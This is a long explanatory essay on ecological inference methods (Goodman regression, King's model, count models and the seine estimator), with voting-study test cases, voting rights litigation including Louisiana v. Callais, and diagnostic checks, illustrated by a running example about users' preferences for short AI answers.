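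Sometimes an analyst does not know either sign but expects them to match. Elzayn and colleagues call this contextual reinforcement, and argue that it holds for Covid-19 vaccination in the United States. If Republicans are more hesitant than Democrats in the same county, Republican counties will probably also have laxer policies and less social pressure to get vaccinated, which lowers everyone's vaccination rate. They checked this against the health records of about a million people, linked to voter registration, and found that both associations had the expected sign. Under this assumption, county totals implied a vaccination rate between 61% and 81% for Democrats and between 33% and 56% for Republicans. The range for the gap between the parties was about two thirds narrower than the Duncan–Davis range.

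Contextual reinforcement is a much weaker assumption than constancy, but it is enough to answer the most important question, which is which group has the higher rate. Because the neighbourhood gap is always a fraction of Goodman's, the true gap under this assumption has the same sign as the slope across areas. For Robinson's immigrants the two signs were opposite, so an analyst who assumed reinforcement would have wrongly concluded that immigrants were more literate than the native-born. The assumption therefore needs evidence about individuals, such as the vaccination records, or a convincing account of why people live where they do.

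### King's model

In 1997, King set out to combine the Duncan–Davis bounds, which use each area's totals separately, with Goodman regression, which uses only the pattern across areas.

King's model starts from the fact that an area's totals determine one group's rate once the other's is known. For area 2, the accounting identity gives *b* = 3 − 4*a*, so group B's rate falls from 100% to 0 as group A's rises from 50% to 75%. On a graph with group A's rate on one axis and group B's on the other, the possible pairs form a line segment whose ends give the Duncan–Davis bounds. Every area has such a line, and its true pair of rates is one point on it. King calls the plot of all these lines a tomography plot, after the medical scans that reconstruct a cross-section of the body from X-rays taken at many angles.

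To choose a point on each line, King assumes that every area's pair of rates is a random draw from the same truncated bivariate normal distribution. This distribution can be pictured as a single smooth hill over the square, highest above the most common pairs of rates and cut off at the edges so that no rate falls below 0 or above 100%. Five numbers describe the hill: its centre in each direction, its spread in each direction, and the correlation between the two groups' rates. King also assumes that a group's average rate does not depend on group shares and that, given those shares, areas vary independently of one another.

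The totals contain information about all five numbers. As in Goodman regression, the way overall shares rise or fall with *x* indicates the centre. The spreads and the correlation come from how widely areas scatter around that trend, because

variance of *t* = *σ*ᴀ²*x*² + *σ*ʙ²(1 − *x*)² + 2*σ*ᴀʙ*x*(1 − *x*)

where *σ*ᴀ² and *σ*ʙ² are the variances of the two groups' rates and *σ*ᴀʙ is their covariance. (Strictly, these are the centre and spreads after the edges have been cut off.) Where almost everyone belongs to group A, the scatter reflects only how much group A's rate varies. The software searches for the hill under which the observed totals are most probable.

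It then estimates the rate for each area separately. The height of the hill along an area's line shows how likely each point on the line is, and the average of those points, weighted by their likelihood, is the estimate for that area. The overall rate is the average of the area estimates, weighted by the number of group members in each area.

Two areas are far too few to fit a hill, so suppose the company has data from several hundred, and that the hill peaks at 65% for group A and 35% for group B. In one area, the groups are equal in size and 80% of users prefer short answers, 30 points above the 50% the peak would predict. If the two groups' rates vary equally and independently, the most likely point on the line is 30 points higher for both groups, at 95% for A and 65% for B. If group A's rate hardly varies between areas, the most likely rates are about 65% for A and 95% for B. Both answers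 fit the area's totals and lie within its bounds of 60% to 100% for each group, so the choice between them depends entirely on the estimated shape of the hill.

Bounds help most where they are tight. If an area's totals put group A's rate between 67% and 74%, even a badly wrong assumption about how rates are distributed across areas cannot move the estimate outside that range. King therefore described the model as "strongly robust" to failures of constancy, though he acknowledged that constancy was technically necessary for estimates to converge on the truth as areas are added. Bounds give little protection for a group that is a small minority everywhere, because they usually rule nothing out.

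### The dispute over King's model

King called the book *A Solution to the Ecological Inference Problem*, a claim that Freedman, Klein, Ostland and Roberts sharply disputed in their 1998 review, *On "Solutions" to the Ecological Inference Problem*. They tested the method on data for which the truth was known and reported that King's estimates were often far from the truth and about as good as Goodman's, that the neighbourhood model did better, and that King's diagnostic checks were unreliable.

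King (1999), in *The Future of Ecological Inference Research*, replied that the reviewers had misunderstood both the method and their own results, and had refused to share their data and software. In a response reprinted as *Rejoinder to King* (2009), the reviewers said that King had refused first. They accepted that the method works when its assumptions hold, but objected that the checks did not show in which cases it would work.

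McCue (1999), an observer outside the dispute, thought that it had obscured the statistics. *The Statistical Foundations of the "EI" Method* argues that King had reinvented a standard technique for predicting individual cases from a fitted distribution. The technique might improve the estimates for single areas, but McCue doubted that it would much improve the estimate of a group's overall rate. Each area's estimate is roughly the centre of the fitted distribution plus an adjustment for how far the area departs from the trend. When there are many areas and none dominates, the adjustments average out and leave only the centre, which an analyst could have estimated directly.

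McCue also claimed, incorrectly, that King had derived the wrong distribution along each line. A slice through a truncated normal distribution is itself a truncated normal distribution, as Kuriwaki and McCartan confirm.

Their 2026 reassessment resolves much of the rest. In King's model, each area's rates come from the same single-peaked distribution, whatever the area's group shares, so the average rate cannot depend on those shares. This is the constancy assumption, and it makes King's model a form of Goodman regression that also specifies how areas scatter around the line. Specifying the scatter lets the model use the bounds, which often makes estimates more accurate when the number of areas is limited, but it does not remove the error that arises when constancy is false.

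Kuriwaki and McCartan demonstrate this with 20 simulated precincts that satisfy King's assumptions. The true rate for one group was 50.8%. Goodman regression gave 50.9% and King's model 51.1%. They then added a precinct where the group made up 90% of voters and its rate was 100%. The true overall rate rose only to 53%, but the new precinct was at the far end of the regression line and tilted it, so the Goodman estimate was now more than 40 points too high. King's estimate was not much better.

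On this account, the reviewers were right that the method could not correct for a false assumption, and King was right that Goodman regression wasted information. Neither point supports the neighbourhood model in general. Its success on the reviewers' data shows that neighbours were alike in those data, but neighbours may not be alike in how they want an AI system to answer.

### More than two groups or answers

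King's original model handles two groups and two answers. With more groups or answers, the model's truncated normal distribution becomes very hard to compute with, so researchers turned to models of counts, which treat the number of people in an area who give each answer as the result of random draws, like repeated throws of a loaded die.

The widely used version, which Rosen and colleagues published in 2001, treats each person in an area as an independent draw with the same probabilities, averaged over the groups. Suppose an area has 500 members of group A, who all want short answers, and 500 of group B, none of whom do. Exactly 500 users want short answers, but the model gives each of the 1,000 a 50% chance, so it gets the average right but wrongly expects the total to vary by about 16 either way. It also draws each group's rates separately, so it doesn't allow for the two groups' rates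 rising and falling together from area to area.

Greiner and Quinn's 2009 model corrects both faults by giving each group its own die and letting the groups' rates be correlated. The software for it is no longer available from the main public archive for the statistical language R, which limits the model's use. Kuriwaki and McCartan show that in both models an area's expected counts are a straight-line function of its group shares, so without information about other characteristics of the areas, the count models also depend on constancy.

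### Controlling for the characteristics of areas

If constancy fails because areas differ in other ways, an analyst who can measure those differences can weaken the assumption. The weaker version, coarsening at random, requires constancy only among areas with similar measured characteristics. For example, white voters in Seattle can vote differently from those in a rural Republican county in Georgia, as long as, among places with similar incomes, education and past voting, white voters' average preferences do not depend on how many of their neighbours are white.

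Suppose a company has four areas of equal size. In two of them most people use its assistant on a computer, and in the other two most use a phone.

| | Group A's share of users | Prefer short answers |
|---|---|---|
| Computer area 1 | 20% | 42% |
| Computer area 2 | 40% | 44% |
| Phone area 1 | 40% | 56% |
| Phone area 2 | 80% | 72% |

In the data behind these totals, 40% of group B prefers short answers in every area. Group A's rate is 50% in computer areas and 80% in phone areas. A third of group A lives in computer areas and two thirds in phone areas, so its overall rate is 70%. The constancy assumption fails because group A's rate is higher in the phone areas, where the group is also larger. Ordinary Goodman regression on the four points gives 82% for group A and 31% for group B.

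Adding the kind of area to the regression as a further term improves the estimates to 74% and 37%, but they are still wrong. This regression fits two parallel lines, one for each kind of area, which implies that using a phone shifts both groups' rates by the same amount, whereas here it affects only group A.

The accounting identity shows what is missing. Write *z* for the characteristic, with 0 for computer areas and 1 for phone areas, and let the average rates be *p* + *qz* for group A and *r* + *sz* for group B. Then

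*t* = *r* + (*p* − *r*)*x* + *sz* + (*q* − *s*)*xz*

The last term contains the product of the characteristic and the group share, which statisticians call an interaction. Leaving it out forces *q* and *s* to be equal. When it is included, both lines start at 40% for group B but can have different slopes, so the line for computer areas ends at 50% for group A and the line for phone areas ends at 80%. Weighting these figures by where each group's members live gives the true rates, 70% for group A and 40% for group B.

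Kuriwaki and McCartan show that this follows from coarsening at random in general. Among areas with the same characteristics, the overall share must be a linear function of the group shares, whatever those characteristics are and however they affect preferences. An analyst can therefore enter the group shares linearly, even if unsure whether to enter income as it stands, on a logarithmic scale or in bands. In their simulation with the unusual precinct, adding a characteristic that set that precinct apart brought the regression estimate back to 51%.

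Some earlier researchers objected to such controls in voting rights cases, where courts ask whether groups vote differently, whatever the reason. Controlling for income might seem to remove a difference that the court wants to know about. The final averaging step meets this objection. The regression uses the characteristic to estimate the rate in each kind of area, and the final step averages those rates using the areas' actual proportions. In the example, the estimate of 70% therefore still includes the effect of group A's members living mostly in phone areas.

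But the method needs group shares to vary among areas that are alike. If every phone area were 80% group A and every computer area 20%, there would be only one point on each line and no way to find its slope. The two areas in the running example have this problem, so no control can help there. Kuriwaki and McCartan give the example of the vote for the segregationist George Wallace in the 1968 presidential election. In North Carolina, Wallace did better in counties with more Black residents because white voters there supported him more strongly. The share of a county's people who were enslaved in 1860 might explain that pattern, but it predicts the county's Black share in 1968 so closely that little variation remains to estimate from.

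### The estimator in seine

The effects of area characteristics may be curved or depend on one another. With dozens of characteristics, a regression that allows for every possibility has too many terms to fit reliably. *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data*, also by McCartan and Kuriwaki, proposes the method used in the seine software for this situation.

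The method begins with a flexible regression, in which many transformed versions of the characteristics interact with the group shares. A penalty shrinks the coefficients to keep the regression from fitting noise. This makes predictions more stable but biases the estimated group rates, so the method adds a correction based on weights.

In the running example, Goodman regression's estimate for group A is 4/3 of area 2's overall share minus 1/3 of area 1's, or 80% − 13% = 67%. These weights cancel group B's contributions, since 4/3 of its 20% population share in area 2 equals 1/3 of its 80% population share in area 1. Group A's weighted population shares add up to 1. The seine software searches for weights with the same property that also balance the characteristics, so that the weighted areas resemble the places where group A's members live.

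The final estimate combines the two parts:

group A's rate = Σ *w*ᵢ*f*(*z*ᵢ) + Σ *α*ᵢ(*t*ᵢ − *t̂*ᵢ)

Here *f*(*z*ᵢ) is the regression's prediction of group A's rate in area *i*, *w*ᵢ is the fraction of the group's members who live there, and *α*ᵢ is the area's weight. The difference *t*ᵢ − *t̂*ᵢ is the area's actual overall share minus the regression's prediction of it. If the regression is right, its errors are random and the correction averages out to zero. If the regression is wrong but the weights are right, the correction removes the regression's error. Statisticians call such an estimator doubly robust because, with enough areas, it approaches the true value as long as either the regression or the weights are correct.

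The calculation is faster than the simulations that King's model and the count models require, so controlling for many characteristics is practical. It also gives a standard error without assuming that group rates follow a particular distribution, such as the normal. The correction can occasionally push an estimate below 0% or above 100%, even if the analyst has kept the regression's predictions within those limits.

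Double robustness protects against mistakes in how the measured characteristics enter the calculation, but not against coarsening at random being false. Suppose users in phone areas are also younger, and age affects how group A likes its answers, but the company has no figures on age. If group A's share is related to age even among areas with the same phone use, the regression and the weights will both be wrong, and adding more areas will not correct them. The software can calculate how strong an unmeasured characteristic would have to be to change a conclusion, but judging whether one that strong exists requires knowledge of the users.

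## What went wrong in voting studies where the truth was known

Secret ballots usually prevent anyone from checking an ecological inference. But in a few voting studies, researchers can compare the estimates with a survey, a public register or ballot records. *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference* examines three such cases, and the constancy assumption fails in all of them.

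### George Wallace in 1968

Wallace ran as a third-party candidate and won over a third of the vote in the former Confederate states. In North Carolina he did better in counties where a larger share of residents were Black, while in neighbouring South Carolina he did worse in such counties. An analyst who extended each state's trend line to an imaginary county where everyone was Black would conclude that Black voters favoured Wallace in North Carolina and rejected him in South Carolina.

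A survey from the time contradicts the second conclusion. Among Black respondents in the former Confederate states who said they had voted, only 0.3% reported voting for Wallace. People sometimes misreport their votes, but hardly often enough to explain the gap between the survey and the North Carolina estimate. Newly enfranchised Black voters also had little reason to back a candidate who was running against the civil rights movement.

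Wallace's extra votes came from white voters in the counties with more Black residents. Observers at the time reasoned that many white voters had turned against the Democratic administration over the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965. White support had to be much higher in those counties to produce a rising line. If almost no Black residents voted for Wallace, his share of a county's adults was roughly the white share of adults multiplied by the proportion of white adults who voted for him. For example, if 18% of white adults voted for him in a county that was 10% Black, he would have the votes of about 16% of all adults. In a county that was 40% Black, he would need 27% of white adults just to reach the same 16%.

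These county figures are shares of all adults of voting age, so a person who stayed at home counts the same as one who voted for another candidate. The Census Bureau estimated from surveys that turnout among registered voters in the South was about 10 points lower for Black people than for white people. South Carolina's falling line may therefore partly reflect this difference in turnout. Low turnout cannot explain the rising line in North Carolina, because Black residents who stayed at home added nothing to Wallace's total.

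Controlling for county characteristics did not solve the problem either. Kuriwaki and McCartan ran the seine estimator on counties in eleven former Confederate states, with controls for state, farm households, education and income. They still estimated white support for Wallace at about 10 points below support among everyone else. The controls evidently left out most of what made white voters in heavily Black counties different.

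### Party registration in North Carolina

North Carolina also provides a much more exact test, because its public voter file lists the race, party and precinct of every registered voter. Kuriwaki and McCartan combined the records of 5.1 million voters into totals for 2,465 precincts, then tried to recover each racial group's party registration from the totals alone. Party registration is closely related to how people vote, though not identical to it.

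The comparison covered four methods: Goodman regression, King's model, Rosen and colleagues' count model, and the seine estimator. Only the seine estimator used controls, which were education, age, income, population density and distance to a large city or research university.

| Registered as Democrats | White | Black | Hispanic | Gap, Black minus white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 19.5% | 73.8% | 33.2% | 54 points |
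| Goodman regression | 17.5% | 84.8% | 8.1% | 67 points |
| King's model | 13.8% | 85.8% | 85.9% | 72 points |
| Count model | 17.8% | 83.3% | 12.3% | 66 points |
| seine, with controls | 17.6% | 84.2% | 28.7% | 67 points |

All four methods overestimated Black voters' Democratic registration and underestimated white voters', exaggerating the gap by between 11 and 18 points. Based on the standard errors, only one of the twelve estimates, seine's for Hispanic voters, has a 95% confidence interval that contains the true value. Controls made the estimates for Hispanic voters much more accurate but barely improved the estimates of the gap between Black and white voters. On that gap, seine was more accurate than King's model but no more accurate than the count model or Goodman regression, which had no controls.

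The main error comes from differences among Black voters. Those who live in heavily Black precincts are more likely to be Democrats than those who live in mixed ones. The Democratic share is therefore higher in heavily Black precincts both because more of the voters are Black and because the Black voters there are more Democratic. A regression that assumes each group's Democratic rate is the same in every precinct attributes the whole increase to the larger share of Black voters, so it puts the Black rate too high and the white rate too low.

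Only 17 of the 2,465 precincts are more than 90% Black, but they lie near the end of the line, where they have a large effect on its slope, like the unusual precinct in Kuriwaki and McCartan's simulation.

Distance from a large city or university accounts for some of the voting differences within racial groups. White and Hispanic voters who live closer are less Republican than those further out, and the relation is curved, which is a reason to use a flexible method such as seine. Kuriwaki and McCartan suggest that controlling for distance had little effect because precincts at a similar distance from a city differ too little in racial make-up.

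The Hispanic estimates are the most erratic. Hispanic voters make up 5% of the file and no more than 27% of any precinct, so every method has to extrapolate far beyond the data. Goodman regression estimated that 8% of them were registered Democrats and King's model estimated 86%, when the truth was 33%. King's model handles only two groups and two outcomes, so Kuriwaki and McCartan ran it separately for each race and each party. Its estimates for Hispanic voters were 86% Democratic, 28% independent and 0.3% Republican, which add up to 114%. Comparing Hispanic voters with everyone else also combines Black and white voters into one group. If Hispanic voters tend to live near Black voters, the model may attribute some Black voters' Democratic registrations to Hispanic voters.

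The count model had a different weakness, which was that its estimates depended heavily on how it classified one small party. The estimates in the table come from a version that counts Libertarians, who are 0.6% of registered voters, as independents. When Kuriwaki and McCartan gave Libertarians a separate category, the model's estimate of Democratic registration fell from 83% to 42% among Black voters and rose from 18% to 28% among white voters. This change, which many analysts would consider trivial, reduced the estimated gap between Black and white voters from 66 points to 15.

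Estimates for single precincts can be further off than these statewide figures. In 2015 the political scientist Justin de Benedictis-Kessner used voter files from five states to test estimates of party registration by race in each precinct. Goodman regression was wrong by 68 percentage points on average, or 25 after he cut off impossible values. King's model and the count model were each wrong by about 15.

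### Ticket splitting

Voters split their tickets when they choose one party's candidate for president and another party's for a different office, such as the House of Representatives. In an ecological inference, the groups are the supporters of each presidential candidate, and the unknown rate is the share of each group who split their tickets. Election offices publish the totals for each contest but usually not how individual voters combined their choices.

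In 1998 Barry Burden and David Kimball applied King's model to totals for congressional districts and reported the first accurate estimates of ticket splitting in each district. They concluded that people split their tickets mainly because one party's congressional campaign was much stronger than the other's, not because they wanted to divide power between the parties.

Cho and Gaines, in *The Limits of Ecological Inference* (2004), called the technique "highly suspect in general" and especially unhelpful with these data. They give the example of a district with 100 voters, of whom 60 chose the Democrat for president and 30 chose the Democrat for the House. The totals show only that 30 to 60 of the Democrat's presidential voters chose the Republican for the House, and that 0 to 30 of the other 40 voters chose the Democrat. Cho and Gaines also constructed data that broke King's assumption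 of a single-peaked distribution, but the plot of those data still seemed to indicate a single peak.

They also objected to the constancy assumption, which here means that crossover rates are unrelated to how well each presidential candidate did in the district. Burden and Kimball also used King's model in their book *Why Americans Split Their Tickets*. Neither side had the true rates, so the dispute stayed theoretical.

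Some American election offices have since released anonymous records of individual ballots. Kuriwaki and McCartan used records from the 2020 election to calculate the true rates for 63 congressional districts in 14 states, and then estimated the same rates from precinct totals. Across all the records, 5.2% of people who voted for Joe Biden or Donald Trump chose the other party's House candidate. The methods mostly underestimated this ticket splitting. More than half of the count model's estimates were 2 to 3 points too low. King's model was somewhat closer but also tended to be too low, and regression without controls was wrong by 3.4 points on average. These errors are smaller than those in North Carolina, but because only about 5% of voters split their tickets, an estimate 2 or 3 points too low misses around half of them.

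In the part of Wisconsin's 8th district with ballot records, 16% of Biden voters also voted for the Republican House member, Mike Gallagher. The regression line implied that 9% of Biden voters and 102% of Trump voters had chosen him.

Two invented precincts of equal size reproduce these figures almost exactly. In both, 97% of Trump voters choose Gallagher, but Biden voters are more willing to cross over where they are a small minority.

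| | Biden's share of voters | Biden voters who choose Gallagher | Gallagher's overall share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precinct 1 | 20% | 27% | 83% |
| Precinct 2 | 60% | 12% | 46% |

From precinct 1 to precinct 2, Gallagher's overall share falls by 37 points as Biden's rises by 40. A straight line through the two precincts gives Gallagher 9% in a precinct with only Biden voters and 101.5% in one with only Trump voters. In fact, 16% of all the Biden voters in the two precincts chose Gallagher. The line is too steep because Gallagher loses votes in precinct 2 both from having fewer Trump voters there and from the Biden voters there being more loyal to their party.

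The real ballots follow the same pattern. Biden voters were least likely to split their tickets in precincts where nearly everyone voted for Biden, and Trump voters where nearly everyone voted for Trump. Cho and Gaines said that this relation between ticket-splitting and presidential support would undermine the estimates. The ballots show that the assumption behind Burden and Kimball's figures was false in 2020. They do not show how far off the figures were, because those came from earlier elections and from totals for whole districts.

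Controls improved the estimates only modestly. Most of the controls that Kuriwaki and McCartan could find described whole counties, which are much larger than precincts. More fundamentally, crossover rates vary with presidential support itself, so comparing only precincts with similar support for Biden removes the variation that the regression relies on.

The most accurate method was an older one by the Danish political scientist Søren Thomsen. It treats each voter as having an underlying leaning in each contest, and it rescales vote shares to stretch differences near 0% and 100%. This seems to suit rare behaviour such as ticket splitting. But its estimates also tended to be too low, and the version tested handles only two groups and two choices and cannot use controls.

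### Rich states and rich voters

In Wisconsin and in North Carolina's voter file, the estimates had the right direction but the wrong size. State-level data on income and voting in the United States could mislead an analyst about the direction too, as with Wallace, because rich people tended to vote Republican even though rich states tended to vote Democratic. In 2004 George W. Bush, a Republican, won 59% of the vote in Mississippi, the poorest state, and 44% in Connecticut, one of the richest. But in that year's exit polls, he won just over 60% of voters with household incomes above $200,000 and 36% of those with incomes below $15,000.

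In 2007, Andrew Gelman, Boris Shor, Joseph Bafumi and David Park explained the contrast in *Rich State, Poor State, Red State, Blue State* with a model that lets the relation between income and voting vary by state. Richer people were much more likely than poorer people to vote Republican in Mississippi, but income made little difference in Connecticut. Poor people voted fairly similarly across the country, so the divide between rich and poor states came mostly from their richer residents.

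We can see how this affects an ecological inference by imagining two states of equal size, each with a higher-income and a lower-income group of voters.

| | Higher-income share of voters | Republican vote, higher income | Republican vote, lower income | Republican vote overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorer state | 40% | 70% | 50% | 58% |
| Richer state | 60% | 45% | 43% | 44% |

In both states, higher-income voters are more likely to vote Republican than lower-income voters. Across the two states, 55% of higher-income voters and 47% of lower-income voters vote Republican. Goodman regression, which uses only the overall vote shares and the income mix, estimates that 17% of higher-income voters and 86% of lower-income voters vote Republican.

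The relation between income and voting among individuals has since changed. In the 2024 exit polls, Kamala Harris, the Democrat, narrowly won voters with household incomes of $100,000 or more, while Trump narrowly won those with incomes below $50,000. Rich states such as Connecticut and Massachusetts still voted Democratic, and poor ones such as Mississippi and West Virginia still voted Republican. Someone who inferred from this state pattern that richer people vote Democratic would have been wrong in 2004 and roughly right in 2024. Only data about individuals could reveal the difference.

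### Voting rights cases

US courts have considered estimates like these for forty years. Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act, which Congress amended in 1982, forbids election rules that give members of a racial group less opportunity than other voters to elect candidates of their choice. A state can reduce that opportunity by dividing a minority community among several districts so that other voters outnumber it in each one.

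The plaintiffs in Los Angeles County had to meet the test set in the leading case, *Thornburg v. Gingles* (1986), which concerned districts in North Carolina. Before a judge would weigh the wider circumstances, plaintiffs had to show that the minority was large and compact enough to form a majority in a reasonably drawn district, that its members tended to vote alike, and that the white majority usually defeated the minority's preferred candidates.

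The last two requirements concern group rates, which experts estimate from precinct totals. In *Gingles*, the plaintiffs' expert used Goodman regression and a simpler check that looked only at precincts where nearly everyone was the same race. Later experts added King's model and the count models. The simpler check does not extend a line beyond the data, but it covers only people who live among their own group. In North Carolina's voter file, it would therefore also have made Black voters look more Democratic than they are.

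Experts can be falsely reassured when two methods agree. In 2022, Matt Barreto and colleagues found that King's model and the count model gave similar estimates for real elections, but they had no true figures to check those estimates against. In North Carolina, where the true figures were known, both methods exaggerated the gap between Black and white voters.

A court that asked only whether Black and white voters in North Carolina differ would still have got the right answer, because the true gap is 54 points. The error matters more when someone uses the estimates to draw a district. Suppose party registration worked like a vote between two candidates, and all the voters were Black or white. At the true rates, a district would have to be 56% Black for the Democrat to win. King's estimates imply that just over 50% would be enough. A mapmaker who relied on them and drew a 51% Black district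 would give the Democrat only about 47% of the vote. Overestimating polarisation can therefore lead to districts where minority voters still lose.

Under *Gingles*, plaintiffs did not have to explain why racial groups voted differently, but the U.S. Supreme Court changed that on 29 April 2026 in *Louisiana v. Callais*. Black residents are about a third of Louisiana's population, but in 2022 the state adopted a map in which they formed a majority in only one of its six congressional districts. A federal judge found that the map probably violated Section 2. The state then drew a second majority-Black district, and other voters challenged the new map as racial discrimination. The Supreme Court struck it down by six votes to three, holding that Section 2 had never required the second district.

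The majority kept the *Gingles* framework but made each part of it harder to satisfy:

- Plaintiffs who propose an alternative map must draw it without using race, and it must meet all of the state's legitimate goals, including its partisan ones.
- Their evidence on voting must control for party, and must show racial bloc voting that party affiliation cannot explain.
- The review of wider circumstances must focus on intentional discrimination in the present, so past discrimination counts for much less.

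In the Louisiana case, the plaintiffs had shown that Black and white voters consistently supported different candidates, but the U.S. Supreme Court found this insufficient because their analysis had not controlled for party. Justice Elena Kagan objected in her dissent that in most places racial groups express their different preferences through party, so plaintiffs must now prove polarised voting after removing most of it from the data. The majority said that plaintiffs need not prove that a state intended to discriminate, only that the evidence supports a strong inference that it did. Kagan still expected nearly all such cases to fail. Where Black voters mostly support Democrats, a state can say that it wants only safe Republican seats, and no map with an additional majority-Black district will meet that goal. Many cases may therefore end before a judge looks at any estimate of how groups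 voted.

When a case does get that far, the expert has a harder statistical problem than before. The expert must now compare, for example, Black Democrats with white Democrats, rather than all Black voters with all white voters. These groups are smaller. In North Carolina, white Democrats are about 14% of registered voters, so few precincts are likely to consist mostly of them. The state's voter file does show how many live in each precinct, but Texas, Georgia and several other southern states do not register voters by party, so the sizes of the groups there are uncertain as well. Controlling for each precinct's party balance would not solve this, because it compares precincts with a similar party balance, not voters of the same party.

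Studying primary elections is one way to avoid the problem, since everyone who votes in a Democratic primary has chosen the same party's contest. The majority cited *Gingles* as a good example because most white voters there had refused to support Black candidates in Democratic primaries. But people who vote in primaries may differ from those who vote only in general elections, and a primary with no Black candidate or no real contest may reveal little about racial divisions.

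*How the U.S. Supreme Court Erased a Key Voting Rights Win* (Bedillion, 2026) reports that *Callais* has already undone a victory by Black voters in Mississippi, whose case was supposed to lead to special elections for the state supreme court under fairer maps. *The Supreme Court has left limited alternatives for protecting minority voting rights* (Wang, 2026) lists state voting rights acts among the few remaining options. Courts may now use ecological inference mainly in cases under these state laws. An election law expert interviewed in *WashU Expert* (Schoenherr, 2026) thought the results of the November 2026 midterms might have softened the ruling's immediate political impact, but not its long-term consequences for minority representation.

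### People who live among their own group

In all four cases, group members who live among their own group differ from those who live elsewhere, and the direction of that difference determines the error. Black voters in North Carolina are more Democratic than white voters, and those in heavily Black precincts are more Democratic still. Biden voters are less likely than Trump voters to choose a Republican for the House, and even less likely in strongly pro-Biden precincts. When what sets a group apart is more pronounced where the group is concentrated, the estimates exaggerate the gap between groups.

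When a group is less distinctive in places where it makes up more of the population, the estimates make the gap between groups too small or reverse it. White voters supported Wallace far more than Black voters did, but less so in the whitest counties of North Carolina. In 2004 richer people were more Republican than poorer people, but less so in rich states. So although overestimated polarisation is common in studies of recent American elections, ecological inference does not always produce it. An analyst cannot tell from the totals alone whether the estimated gap is too large, too small or reversed.

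These differences can arise because people move to places that suit them, because neighbours and local conditions influence them, or because of a third factor such as income. The reason doesn't matter when estimating the group's present rate, since each one breaks the constancy assumption in the same way.

The error is usually worst for members who live outside the areas where their group is concentrated. Under the true rates assumed earlier in the running example, Goodman regression's estimate of 67% for group A is 5 points too high for members in area 2, where the group is the majority, and 19 points too high for members in area 1, most of whom do not want short answers.

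## Testing an estimate when the truth is unknown

Most analysts have no voter file or ballot records to check an estimate against, so they cannot measure its error, but they can look for conditions that make a large error likely. Cho and Gaines name three minimum conditions for attempting an ecological inference: the totals should appear informative about individuals, there should be some evidence that grouping people into areas has not introduced a bias the model ignores, and the analyst should have a good theory of how individuals behave. An analyst can judge how informative the totals are from the totals alone, but needs outside knowledge to rule out bias.

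### Impossible estimates

The quickest check is to compare each estimate with the Duncan–Davis bounds, which always lie between 0 and 100%. An estimate outside these bounds is certainly wrong. With few areas, the cause may just be chance, but with many, *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference* treats such an estimate as a probable sign that the constancy assumption, or its weaker version with controls, is false.

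In North Carolina, the seine estimator put the share of Black voters registered as Republicans at −4.1%, with a standard error of 0.7 points. Goodman regression gave −1.6%, and the true share was 2.8%. King's model gave 0.7% and the count model gave 1.4%, which are possible figures only because neither model can produce a negative one. An analyst who uses either model should also run a plain regression, because an impossible estimate could warn of a problem that these models would hide.

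Adding controls sometimes corrects a biased estimate. *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data* tests the seine method on 1,759 precincts around Miami, where voter records show each group's actual party registration. Without controls, the regression estimated negative Republican registration rates for Black and Asian voters, and rates 9 points too high for white and Hispanic voters. One likely reason is that Cuban Americans lean Republican. In census tracts where most Hispanic voters were of Cuban origin, 40% of Hispanic registrants were Republicans, compared with 24% elsewhere. With controls for Cuban origin and many other characteristics, the method's estimates were off by 2 points for white voters, 2.5 for Black voters and 0.4 for Hispanic voters.

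Passing this check is weak evidence. In the running example, Goodman regression's estimate of 67% for group A would pass even though the true rates assumed earlier violate the constancy assumption.

### Too little variation, too much extrapolation

Regression estimates the gap between two groups from the way the overall share changes as the mix of groups changes, so it needs areas with different mixes. If constancy holds, the standard error of the gap is about

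*s* / (√*n* × SD(*x*))

where *s* is the typical distance of an area's overall share from the line, *n* is the number of areas and SD(*x*) is the standard deviation of group A's share across them.

Suppose a company has 400 areas, with a typical distance of 5 points. If group A's share has a standard deviation of 30 points across the areas, the 95% margin of error for the gap is about ±1.6 points. If the groups are men and women, whose shares might have a standard deviation of only 2 points, the margin is about ±25 points, which is why estimates of the gender gap in voting are so unstable. The company would need 90,000 such areas to reduce that margin to ±1.6. These margins don't include any error from contextual effects.

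Estimating a small group's rate also means extending the line much further. Suppose group A averages 5% of users, again with a standard deviation of 2 points. Its estimated rate is the height of the line at 100%, 95 points away from the average area, and the margin is about ±23 points. The majority's estimated rate is the height at 0%, only 5 points away, and its margin is about ±1.3 points. Both margins assume that the line stays straight beyond the observed areas, which cannot be confirmed from the totals.

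One measure of this problem that accounts for controls is the average squared weight in the seine method, after the weights are scaled to average 1. Its minimum is 1, when every area counts equally, and in the running example it is 3.8. McCartan and Kuriwaki calculated it for an air pollution study covering 31,853 zip code areas and 14 groups defined by race and income. The results ranged from 26 to 75, because few of these areas consist entirely of one group. At 75, an estimate is about as noisy as a plain average over 425 areas. They still considered the variation adequate, but expected less precise estimates.

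### Single areas that move the line

An analyst should also refit the regression with each area left out in turn, because a single area can greatly change the estimate. In a simulation by Kuriwaki and McCartan, adding one precinct pushed an estimate more than 40 points off. Cook's distance, which measures how far a regression's predictions move when one point is dropped, was 34.6 for the added precinct and below 0.2 for every other.

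Leaving out one area at a time can miss a cluster of unusual areas, because the rest of the cluster still influences the fitted line. For North Carolina, it would make sense to drop all 17 precincts that are more than 90% Black and see whether the estimates change. If they do, the analyst needs to find out what makes those precincts different and, if possible, control for it. The precincts still belong in the final analysis because the people in them are part of the group too.

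### Controls that use up the variation

With controls, the regression compares only areas with similar characteristics, so its precision depends on how much group shares still vary among those areas. If the controls predict a fraction *R*² of the variation in group A's share, and the scatter around the line stays the same, the standard error grows by a factor of 1/√(1 − *R*²). That factor is 1.4 when *R*² is 50%. When *R*² is 99%, it is 10, which would turn a margin of ±1.6 points into ±16. Controlling for slavery in 1860 increases the standard error in this way in a study of the Wallace vote. Before looking at any preferences, an analyst can spot the problem by regressing group shares on the proposed controls.

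The number of controls matters less than how well they predict group shares. In McCartan and Kuriwaki's simulations, where the controls predicted at most half of the variation, going from one control to ten hardly changed the error, but going from two groups to ten increased it substantially.

### Looking for a bend

McCartan and Kuriwaki also propose a test of coarsening at random, which implies a straight-line relationship among similar areas. They add curved terms to the regression and shuffle the data many times to see how much those terms would improve the fit by chance. A larger improvement in the real data is evidence against the assumption.

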